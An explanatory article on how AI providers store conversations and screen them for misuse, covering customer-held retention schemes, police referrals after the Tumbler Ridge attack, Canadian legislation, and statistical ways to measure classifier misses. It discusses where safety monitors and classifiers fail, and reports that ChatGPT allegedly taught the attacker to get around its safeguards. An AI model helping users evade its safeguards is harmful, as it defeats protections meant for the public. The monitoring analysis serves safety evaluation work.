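Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect on 9 June 2026. It changed little for most customers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. It affected organisations that had negotiated zero data retention, which had to switch storage on, but only for workspaces that used the new models. On Amazon's and Google's own platforms, the stored text stayed with the cloud company. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that Anthropic did not impose a similar rule on the latest version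 of its Opus model.

By default, no Anthropic staff can read stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires keeping them. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, it can keep flagged content for up to two years.

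These limits did not satisfy customers whose contracts or regulators forbade any outside storage, and many businesses declined to use Fable 5. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". But it called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

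Instead of following Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed on 19 August that eligible business customers could use its most capable models with zero data retention. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system to look for patterns across requests. Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic was preparing to soften its rule. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the 30-day retention period but moves the text into storage that the customer controls.

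Until that system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. This is hard to reconcile with its statement in August that storage was essential. Anthropic may have assumed, reasonably, that a large bank is unlikely to attack anyone, but it warned in its own announcement that thieves steal such companies' credentials and that this is difficult to detect without monitoring. It seems to have accepted a gap in its monitoring for almost three months to keep these customers.

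### Where the text goes under each design

Fable 5's classifiers check each request, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards adds a second check. After the model answers, the system writes an encrypted record to the customer's cloud storage and promptly deletes its temporary copy. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the record may include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning. The customer holds the encryption keys and decides who gets access.

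Anthropic's software searches the stored records for suspicious patterns. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, describes occasional 15-minute scans. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. Anthropic's *API and data retention* adds that on these two platforms the cloud company is also the data processor, the firm that handles the data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic has that role on its own platform.

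If a scan finds something, the system creates a report called a Safety Case. According to the technology journalist Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the report gives the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but none of their text. The customer's security team investigates and reports back. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the conversations.

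OpenAI's Private Safety Processing comes in two versions. Under zero data retention, the text is kept in storage the customer controls. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the text encrypted and keeps it from human reviewers unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) said that for text on OpenAI's servers, the customer would control the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff would have no copy of them.

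In both versions, automated systems compare related requests. When they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates using its own records and may choose to send some of them to OpenAI, for instance to appeal.

Private Retention doesn't necessarily keep everything. OpenAI may retain flagged content and a sample of requests, according to its documentation. Although a sample is useful for estimating how common misuse is, it is a poor way to reassemble an attack. If OpenAI kept a random 10% of unflagged requests and an attacker spread a task over five of them, the chance of keeping at least two of the five would be about 8%. Sampling whole accounts would avoid this problem for the sampled accounts, but it would miss most of the others.

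Customers also can't count on zero data retention for every future OpenAI model. After notifying particular customers in writing, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for them and move them to Private Retention. If it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can impose stricter terms called Safety Retention, under which it may store flagged content and have staff read it. Anthropic, by contrast, required every customer to accept storage at the start.

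### Who can read encrypted text

Encryption protects stored records from somebody who steals the disk, but a scanning program has to decrypt the records before it can look for attacks, wherever they are stored. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* therefore distinguishes between promising that a company's employees can't see the data and promising that its systems can't. For these scans, both companies promise only that employees can't see it.

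The article, which came out before either system launched, found that both companies had published few technical details and no independent audit. It argued that sensitive work needs the strongest level of privacy, where the provider cannot access the data at all. It also objected that AI companies decide for themselves what counts as unsafe, whereas customers of ordinary cloud services can expect the provider to look at their data only in response to a warrant or similar legal demand. It called the plans "a roadmap, not a guarantee". (The article discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, sits on the board of Amazon, one of the cloud companies that sell access to Claude.)

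The objection about discretion is strong because customers need to know in advance what will trigger a flag, and "potential harm" could cover a lot of legitimate legal or medical work. Still, a company whose model may be helping with an attack has more reason to inspect content than a storage company, which doesn't generate what it stores.

OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to a white paper on Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic has since published instructions for its own system. These documents help customers understand the design, but an outside audit would be better evidence that the running system matches it.

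Confidential computing could supply some of that evidence. The scanning program would run in an isolated part of a processor, where the machine's owner cannot inspect its memory. Before releasing a key, the customer's system would check a signed statement identifying that program, a step called remote attestation. It could then withhold the key if nobody had approved the program.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that such techniques give stronger guarantees than a written policy. He leads the team at OpenAI that builds this kind of infrastructure, so he has a professional interest in the approach, but he also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult for a safety filter because developers have to change it often to catch new attacks, and attestation shows only which version is running. Somebody still has to examine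 each new version and decide whether to trust it.

OpenAI is now testing this approach on the model itself. Even with zero data retention, OpenAI's machines handle readable text while the model works on an answer. Another product, Private Inference, is meant to hide the text from OpenAI at that stage too. The Russian-language report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) says it uses confidential computing and that a small group of companies had access in late November. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* adds that OpenAI had not disclosed how it was implemented or when it would launch. If it works as described, any classifier that reads the conversation will also have to run inside the protected environment.

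### Attacks across several customers

The original argument for storing conversations was partly that it helps catch attacks that span several accounts. Moving the text to customers' own storage makes this harder. If each company's records are in a separate store under separate keys, a scan of one store doesn't cover activity recorded in another.

Suppose the ten messages in the earlier example came through credentials stolen from two companies, five from each. Scanned together, they would give a probability of 37%. Each company would scan only its own five and get about 0.24%, which is probably too low for an alert. Anthropic could connect the two halves if the metadata it receives included such low scores, but it isn't clear whether it does. With more detailed metadata, Anthropic would catch more attacks and also learn more about what its customers are doing.

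The same separation limits what a provider can do with an alert. Suppose Anthropic learns that three firms each had a cyber alert on the same afternoon. It can warn them but can't compare the conversations to see whether one group was responsible for all three alerts, unless the firms share them.

### When the customer reviews its own flags

Under both designs, the customer investigates first. This suits a regulated company, whose staff know which work is legitimate and already have permission to read the documents. It should also work well if the misuse comes from a thief with a stolen key or an agent that has exceeded its instructions, since the company wants to stop both.

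It works badly if the customer is the attacker. A firm set up to sell hacking services would receive a detailed warning that the system had flagged it, and could claim that the work was an authorised test. Anthropic would know about the alert but would have no text to check the claim against. Restricting the system to eligible organisations reduces this risk, but an eligible company could still have a dishonest employee handling its alerts.

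The reviewer may also have trouble seeing the evidence. Exame reports that the system stores its safety records in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. Perhaps Anthropic wants to keep the model's reasoning away from people who might use it to train a competing model. The customer's security team would presumably have to look up the flagged identifiers in its own logs, and a customer without such logs could find it difficult to investigate.

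Someone also has to review the alerts, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes the queue as now the customer's "to staff". A large bank already employs people for this. A start-up with 15 employees may not have a full-time security specialist, so its alerts could go unread and misuse could go unnoticed.

The more confidential an OpenAI customer's text is, the harder it will be for that customer to contest a wrong flag, because the best proof that a conversation was innocent is usually the conversation itself. A law firm, for example, may have no right to show privileged papers to OpenAI. It can then only describe the work in general terms and hope that OpenAI believes it.

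In 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention because it had never stored their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* pointed out that neither company had addressed whether such an order could reach logs on a customer's servers. But a firm that used to discard everything and now has to keep 30 days of records may have more to hand over if it is sued itself.

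### Who gets these protections

Neither system was open to every business by December 2026. Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 23 November as a public beta for eligible customers, with support for Microsoft's Foundry platform still to come. According to the Russian report, OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing in September. By late November, its documentation listed the system as an option for approved customers who set up their own storage and met further technical requirements.

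The protections also cover only some of what those customers do. Anthropic's system applies to requests through its main programming interface but does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or managed agent sessions. OpenAI also excludes uploaded files, batch jobs and stored conversations from zero data retention. An engineer who starts using one of these features could therefore leave the company's data with the provider without realising it.

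Smaller firms may not qualify for zero data retention. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* explains that the company's standard enterprise plan doesn't include it for Claude Code. Customers have to ask Anthropic, which decides whether their account qualifies.

People with personal accounts get neither system. Anthropic described users of its Free, Pro and Max plans as "unaffected" by the June rule, since it already kept their conversations. OpenAI's zero data retention excludes ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and its August preview did not change their settings.

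The difference has practical reasons. Few individuals have a cloud storage account, encryption keys and somebody to investigate alerts, and an attacker can open a personal account much more easily than pass a check designed for banks. But Private Retention shows that a provider can store text on its own servers without letting its staff read it. OpenAI or Anthropic could offer something similar to individuals, perhaps with the keys on the user's phone. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis or a divorce may have as much to keep private as a company, and much less power to negotiate.

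## When a flag leads to human review or the police

The systems that stop an AI company's staff from reading conversations are mostly for business customers. On a personal account, a flag can lead to an employee reading the conversation, then to a ban and occasionally to a report to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps for ChatGPT.

| Step | What leads to it | What the user learns, by OpenAI's account |
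|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Classifiers or other tools detect a possible violation | No notice mentioned |
| Human review | The system has flagged a conversation or an account | No notice mentioned |
| Ban | A reviewer finds a serious enough breach of the rules | That they have crossed a line, and that they can appeal |
| Deeper investigation | The case shows signs of potentially serious harm in the real world | No notice mentioned |
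| Police referral | Conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | No notice mentioned |

The reviewer sees more than the flagged message, because they have to judge it in the context of the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. This context helps them distinguish a crime novelist from someone planning a crime. It also means that one false positive can expose a lot of harmless private conversation to a stranger. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access and work under confidentiality rules.

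OpenAI has good reason not to tell people that it has reported them, since a warning could help a real attacker avoid the police. But someone it reports by mistake may not find out until officers arrive, and so can't correct the mistake first. The appeal OpenAI describes is for its own enforcement decisions, such as bans.

OpenAI may also notify parents about a flag if they have linked their account to a teenager's. It sends alerts about acute distress only after human review, and since July 2026 it has also told parents when it deactivates the teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence.

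In October OpenAI announced a milder response that doesn't depend on a reviewer. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when somebody seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this keeps happening. A wrongly ended chat does much less harm than a wrong report to the police, so OpenAI can reasonably act on weaker evidence. But it has not defined the warning signs.

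### The Tumbler Ridge attack

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* reports that she first killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then a teaching assistant and five children aged 12 to 13 at a nearby school.

OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier. The main primary source is a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy. According to the letter, an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

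The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged managers to alert the Canadian police. The letter does not describe any disagreement among staff.

After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Its system for recognising banned people who come back had missed her. The company then gave the second account to the police.

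It helps to separate three things that can go wrong in such a case:

- **Detection:** the system may fail to notice a dangerous conversation. Here it flagged the first account eight months before the attack.
- **The threshold for acting:** staff may read the conversation and decide that it isn't serious enough to report. This was a human decision under a company rule.
- **Keeping a banned person out:** the operator may close an account without stopping its owner from opening another. This was the one known miss by an automated system.

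A more sensitive classifier would therefore not have changed the decision in June 2025, since the reviewers had already seen the case. It might have made their work harder by giving them more harmless conversations to read. To keep her out, OpenAI would have needed a better way to recognise her when she opened a new account, which usually means collecting more information about everyone.

O'Leary did not say what the second account contained or whether any of its conversations triggered a flag. If they were as violent as those on the first account and none triggered a flag, detection failed as well.

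ChatGPT's answers may also have been at fault. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that an American journalist who revealed some of the conversations found that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. Reporting more users to the police would not fix such a fault.

Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* reports that local police had already visited the attacker's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed firearms. If they had been told about the chats, they might have acted again, or they might only have filed the report.

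### How OpenAI changed its rule

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. A case can now qualify even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She said OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today".

The published rule has changed less than this suggests. In 2025 it required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and the April 2026 version still requires an imminent and credible risk. The attack came eight months after the ban, which few people would call imminent, so the original decision may have been a fair reading of a rule that was too narrow. The main change is in how much evidence of imminence OpenAI's staff demand.

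The claim that the new rule would have caught the case is plausible but hard to test. OpenAI made it 16 days after the attack, when everyone involved knew what the user had done. A better test would be to give reviewers a batch of old cases, including this one with the identifying details removed, and count how many they would refer. If they referred the Tumbler Ridge account but also half of the others, the rule's success in this case would be much less impressive.

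According to O'Leary, OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months" before her letter, so probably before the attack. She doesn't mention in the letter whether the company rechecked accounts it had already banned under the stricter rule. An operator that loosens its criteria could recheck its recent bans for violence if it still has the conversations.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, formally apologised for not alerting the police, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. Solomon was not satisfied by the letter, saying in BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for carrying out its promises.

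### Referrals, required reports and government requests

OpenAI's published figures cover three kinds of contact with the authorities, which are easy to confuse.

| Kind of contact | Who starts it | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral of a possible threat to the police | OpenAI, by its own choice | Over 200 | July–September 2026 |
| Report of child sexual abuse material or child endangerment | OpenAI, under a legal duty to report abuse material | 126,597 | January–June 2026 |
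| Request for account details but not conversations | A government | 620 | January–June 2026 |
| Request for content | A government | 146 | January–June 2026 |
| Emergency request | A government | 28 | January–June 2026 |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the figures for January to June. The child safety reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, which reviews them and passes them to the police. The total is not a count of offenders, because OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or image and includes follow-up reports.

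Staff who review abuse images have an easier question to answer than staff who review threats, because they must decide whether an image shows a crime rather than predict whether someone will commit one. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* describes a classifier that could also reduce their workload. In OpenAI's early tests, it cut the number of images needing review by 48% and still found about as many abusive ones.

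When ChatGPT detects an attempt to get such material, it is due to start removing the conversation, pausing the account for 24 hours and showing a warning that directs the user to specialist help. Repeated attempts can lead to account closure and a report to the police.

Government investigators can request data on any account, whether or not it has been flagged. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 requests for account details, 75 for content and 10 emergency requests, and disclosed data in response to 146, 62 and 1 of them respectively. Requests for account details and emergency requests both nearly tripled within half a year.

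Voluntary referrals are the hardest to interpret. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for that figure. Mint, again relaying The Wall Street Journal, put earlier referrals at roughly 15 to 30 cases a year. At more than 200 a quarter, OpenAI would now be referring at least 27 times as many. But the older number comes from unnamed insiders, and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of case.

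OpenAI has not published how many of the 200 people were dangerous, how many the police visited, or which countries they live in. It promises a first safety report with "relevant data" in early 2027. The most useful number in it would be the share of referrals that the police considered justified.

### Whether to report more people

People who want a lower threshold for police referrals, including some at OpenAI, point to deaths that a phone call might have prevented. According to Mint, OpenAI staff met in the summer of 2025 to work out criteria from about ten cases, and investigators pressed for far more referrals while the legal team argued for more privacy. OpenAI has said that reporting too many users could itself do harm, particularly by distressing a young person and their family when officers turn up unannounced.

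OpenAI had told the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a shooting. But it did not report a teenager in Texas who role-played an attack on his school for hours and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. As far as the employees knew, he had not gone on to hurt anyone. That doesn't show that the decision was right, since a 10% chance of a massacre would justify a report, even though no massacre would follow nine times out of ten.

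A rough calculation shows how a lower threshold changes who gets reported. Suppose that 800 million people use a chatbot in a year, and that 80 of them will attempt serious violence and give some sign of it in their conversations. Under a strict rule, staff report 16 of the 80 (20%) and about 80 other people (one in ten million). Under a looser rule, they report 48 of the 80 (60%) and about 800 other people (one in a million).

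| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous people reported | 16 | 48 |
| Dangerous people missed | 64 | 32 |
| Harmless people reported | 80 | 800 |
| Share of reports that are right | 17% | 6% |

Under the looser rule, staff report an extra 32 dangerous people and an extra 720 harmless ones. If the police can stop one in four of the attacks they hear about, this prevents eight more attacks, with 90 extra wrong reports for each. The rule's total of about 850 reports a year is close to OpenAI's recent pace, but the other numbers are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. If staff wrongly reported one person in 100,000 instead of one in a million, there would be 990 extra wrong reports for each additional attack prevented.

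Many people would probably accept 90 wrong reports to prevent a school shooting, at least if a report usually meant a quiet conversation with an officer. They might feel differently if it meant an armed raid. An operator can set its own reporting threshold but has little control over how the police respond, which will vary widely between countries and neighbourhoods.

The calculation also assumes that people go on talking to the chatbot as before. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people show signs of suicidal intent in ChatGPT each week. If fear of the police stopped one in a thousand of them from talking to it, over 1,000 people would lose a place to talk. OpenAI's rule on referrals covers harm to others, and the company directs people at risk of suicide to crisis lines or emergency services, but somebody in a crisis can't be expected to know that.

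Potential attackers might also stop discussing their plans, or move to an open model on their own computer, where no company would see a flag. A lower threshold could then produce fewer useful warnings than the table suggests. Banning a user could also lose warnings, because it ends the conversations in which the operator might have noticed the user getting closer to an attack.

Outside critics worry most about surveillance. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference between that and monitoring a chatbot. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, said that mandatory sharing with the police would increase existing concerns about how much these companies know.

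Geist's comparison is a stronger argument against compulsory screening than against a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI's staff had already read the messages, so most of the intrusion had happened, and the remaining question was whether to pass them on. But screening and referral are hard to separate in practice. A company that can be penalized for not reporting what it knows has a reason to report anything doubtful or to look less carefully.

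Much therefore depends on who makes the decision. Brian Fishman, who heads strategic risks policy at OpenAI, told a British public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders that experts in the legal team make these decisions. This comes from HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a news digest that misdates the Tumbler Ridge attack, so its other details may also be wrong. If it is right, the lawyers decide with advice from clinicians. A company's lawyers have to consider its liability, which may have been a reason to stay silent before February 2026 and is now probably a reason to report.

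### What the law requires

Solomon said after his first meeting with OpenAI that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". The Canadian government's answer was Bill C-34, which it introduced in June 2026. As first published by the Parliament of Canada, the bill's chapter on chatbots does not oblige operators to report dangerous users to the police. Instead, an operator would have to give a new regulator a safety plan that includes:

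- the criteria and processes, "if any", by which it decides whether to notify the police that somebody may kill or seriously injure another person
- how many such notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances

An operator could comply by stating that it has no criteria. It would also have to publish a version of the plan that leaves out the circumstances of each report and anything else that might harm an investigation. The total should normally remain public, which would let outsiders compare companies for the first time.

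The bill would also require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expresses an intention to commit suicide, harm themselves, or kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. This is a response to both false negatives and false positives. If the flag is wrong and the person was only writing a story, they lose a few minutes and nobody visits their home. But someone determined to attack others can ignore the referral.

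The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue give AI companies a strong incentive to be cautious. The bill's chapter on chatbots does not require companies to refer users to the police. But a company that had to publish a low number of referrals after an attack might still come under pressure to report more people.

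CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reports that Bill C-34 was still before a parliamentary committee in late November. In June, officials quoted in CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* expected the bill to take a year to pass and the regulator to take another 18 months to set up. Even on that schedule, the first compulsory figures would not appear before the end of 2028.

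A separate Canadian bill covers what the police may request. The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026) says that it would require electronic service providers to keep more metadata and lower the threshold for the police to see it, in some cases without a warrant. By late November, the House of Commons had passed the bill and the Senate had proposed amendments. The bill could increase the number of government requests without changing when a company must report to the police unprompted.

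Canadian privacy regulators have not settled the matter either. A joint report by four of them in May 2026 covered the personal information OpenAI used to develop ChatGPT, not its screening of conversations. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating the attacker's interactions with OpenAI's products, but according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the inquiry is about how the chatbot's answers use personal information. OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order to hand over documents.

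The courts may rule on a duty to report before Parliament legislates on one. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that families of the shooting's victims have sued OpenAI, and that British Columbia sued it in California in September for failing to warn the police. In November, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chat records sealed. It argued that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

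OpenAI also told the court that it should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats of violence (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). The comparison is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient, while a reviewer has only text from a stranger who may be making up a story. But OpenAI now has clinicians assess its hardest cases, so its position looks a little more like a therapist's than it did in June 2025.

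## How operators can tell whether it works

An operator can estimate how often its classifier blocks wrongly fairly easily. Staff read a random sample of the flagged exchanges, decide which flags were wrong and scale up the result. Complaints from users also help. Misses are much harder to count because they are scattered among millions of exchanges that nobody had a reason to read, and people who get help with a weapon don't report the error.

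Suppose a classifier screens 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Reviewers read 10,000 random exchanges that it did not flag and find nothing harmful. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if n random checks find no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Here that is 3 in 10,000, so the sample can't rule out about 3,000 misses, 30 times the number of harmful exchanges that exist.

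A clean sample doesn't show that the classifier catches anything, because a useless classifier would usually produce one too. If the classifier missed all 100 harmful exchanges, a random sample of one exchange in a thousand would still contain none of them about 90% of the time (0.999^100). If it missed only five, the sample would contain none of them about 99.5% of the time.

Reading more exchanges is hardly practical. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten misses, reviewers would have to read about 2.6 million exchanges. At two minutes each, this would take one person more than 40 years of work and expose many private conversations. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly judge one harmless exchange in a thousand to be harmful, then in a sample of 10,000 they will mistakenly flag about ten harmless exchanges as misses, which is probably more than the number of real misses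 in the sample.

### Trying the filter on live traffic

Anthropic's month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed how often the new system would refuse requests and how much traffic would reach its second stage, before the system affected any users. An operator can also estimate precision by reading the exchanges flagged in such a trial, but it can't calculate recall, because it doesn't know how many harmful exchanges there were.

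A shadow deployment is more informative when another classifier is already in use. If the two agree on all but 1,000 exchanges, reviewers can read those 1,000 in about a week. If they find that an exchange flagged by only one classifier is harmful, the other classifier missed it. The operator then knows which classifier catches more of the harmful exchanges in that traffic, but not which ones both missed.

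People also behave differently once a filter starts blocking. During a shadow deployment, attackers see no new blocks, so they have no reason to try another wording. Honest users get an answer even when the filter flags their question, whereas a real block might lead them to rephrase it several times and trigger several more flags. Both the flag rate and the recall may therefore change when blocking begins.

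In a staged release, the operator lets the filter act but starts with a small group of users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted internal use before more employees could use the model as a coding agent. On 3 September OpenAI gave the model to a limited number of organisations and said paying ChatGPT users would get it within days.

Small stages help operators find software faults and common wrong blocks while few people are affected, but they are poor at finding misses. If the first stage takes 1% of the traffic in the example, it covers 100,000 exchanges, of which on average only one is harmful. Selected organisations probably include even fewer attackers than the general public. Stages can also be too short. In its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can use a computer, OpenAI assumed that somebody building a biological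 weapon would need the model's help for weeks or months. A stage that lasts a few days would end before such a project had got very far.

### Sampling near the threshold

Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort by reading mostly exchanges the classifier almost flagged. They then have to correct for reading some kinds of exchange more often than others. For example, if they read one in ten exchanges of some kind, each miss they find there counts as ten.

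The table divides the unflagged exchanges in the example by score and spreads the same 10,000 readings across them. The numbers are invented.

| Danger score | Exchanges | Read | Harmful ones found | Misses this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 3 | About 30 (plausibly 6 to 88) |
| Middling | 480,000 | 4,800 | 0 | Up to about 300 |
| Low | 9.5 million | 3,200 | 0 | Up to about 8,900 |

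The reviewers have found three attacks that the classifier missed, which engineers can study and use to train it. The reviewers also know that lowering the threshold slightly would catch more attacks, and they can count how many harmless exchanges the change would block.

But the bottom row is even less certain than before, because reviewers read fewer low-scoring exchanges. The method works well only if most of the harmful exchanges that the classifier misses score just below the threshold. The simple classifier tested by Majhi and colleagues confidently rated most attacks from new sources as harmless, so a reviewer focusing on borderline scores would have missed most of them. A reagent disguised as a "food flavoring" might get a low score for the same reason.

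### Planting known attacks

An operator can have staff send harmful requests through the live system from test accounts and count how many the classifier stops. This avoids having to search for rare real attacks. If the classifier stops 190 of 200, its recall on requests of that kind is 95%, with a plausible range of about 91% to 98%. Because the test covers the whole system, it can also reveal an outage or a fault in the software meant to cut off flagged answers.

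The hard part is choosing planted attacks that resemble those of real attackers. Suppose that a classifier stops 95% of planted attacks, but that these represent only 90% of real ones, and that it stops only 20% of the rest. Its true recall, the share of all real attacks it stops, is then 87.5%. If attackers notice which attacks get through and use them more, until they make up half of all attacks, recall falls to 57.5%, while recall on the planted attacks stays at 95%.

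Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, all from testers whose exchanges had never been part of the training data, so the classifiers couldn't benefit from having learned a tester's habits. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best linear probe. The true figure may be higher, because the team counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even after some of the harmful answer had appeared.

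They were less careful when they combined classifiers, choosing the weights that gave the best result on the test set. This tends to make a combination look better than it is. The effect was probably small here, since equal weights did almost as well as the best ones for the combination of the probe and the small external classifier.

OpenAI also reuses old attacks to check whether repairs have lasted. It tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. A second AI attacker that had played no part in training wrote half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests. Those prompts give some idea of how well the defence copes with new attacks.

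### Comparing two detectors

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many fish in a second catch are marked. An operator can estimate the number of harmful exchanges in its traffic in a similar way, by running two detectors on the same traffic and checking how much their confirmed flags overlap. Suppose reviewers confirm 80 harmful exchanges among the first detector's flags and 60 among the second's, with 48 exchanges in both groups.

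The second detector found 48 of the first one's 80 cases, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all harmful exchanges, its own 60 cases imply a total of 100:

total ≈ (80 × 60) / 48 = 100

The first detector found 80 cases and the second found 60. Since 48 of these were the same, they found 92 different cases in total. The estimated total is about 100, so both detectors missed about eight, and the estimated recall is 80% for the first and 60% for the second. This method gives a usable estimate without requiring anyone to read millions of exchanges, as a random sample would.

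It depends on the assumption that the detectors fail independently. Suppose that there were really 150 harmful exchanges and that 50 of them used a code neither detector could read. The counts would still be 80, 60 and 48, and the estimate would still be 100. The first detector's recall would appear to be 80% when it was actually 53%. Any attack that both detectors are unusually likely to miss has this effect, so shared blind spots make the total too low and the classifiers look too good. (If each detector specialises in attacks that the other tends to miss, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high.)

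An operator should therefore choose detectors that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores their classifiers gave to jailbreak attempts and found that scores from two external classifiers agreed more closely than scores from an external classifier and a probe. This makes the probe and an external classifier a better pair for this purpose, but they are still far from independent, because the team trained both on the same kind of data and used another classifier's judgements as the probe's training labels.

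Human investigations that start from victims' reports would be a more independent second source, but they would find far fewer cases. An estimate based on an overlap of two or three cases would be very uncertain.

### Why benchmark scores transfer poorly

Developers often compare classifiers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled examples. Benchmarks are useful for choosing between designs but poorly predict performance on live traffic, partly because harmful examples are much more common in them. A good classifier may be right about nearly everything it flags when half the examples are harmful, yet still be wrong about most or nearly all of its flags when harmful messages are as rare as they are in real use.

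Attacks also change, so an operator who tests a classifier only on attacks from familiar sources can overestimate how well it works. The simple classifier that let through most attacks from new sources had caught nearly all of those from familiar ones.

Even ordinary conversations differ between collections. Cunningham and colleagues set the older pair of classifiers and the exchange classifier to refuse the same share of WildChat conversations, but on Anthropic's own traffic the older pair refused almost twice as much as the exchange classifier.

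A score also depends partly on what the testers count as harmful. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models on nine public benchmarks. One of the models, Qwen3Guard, can be scored strictly, counting borderline content as unsafe, or loosely, counting it as safe. The table shows the F1 scores, out of 100, of its 4-billion-parameter version.

| What the model judged | Strict labels | Loose labels |
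|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | 76.6 | 83.7 |
| Models' answers | 81.1 | 78.8 |

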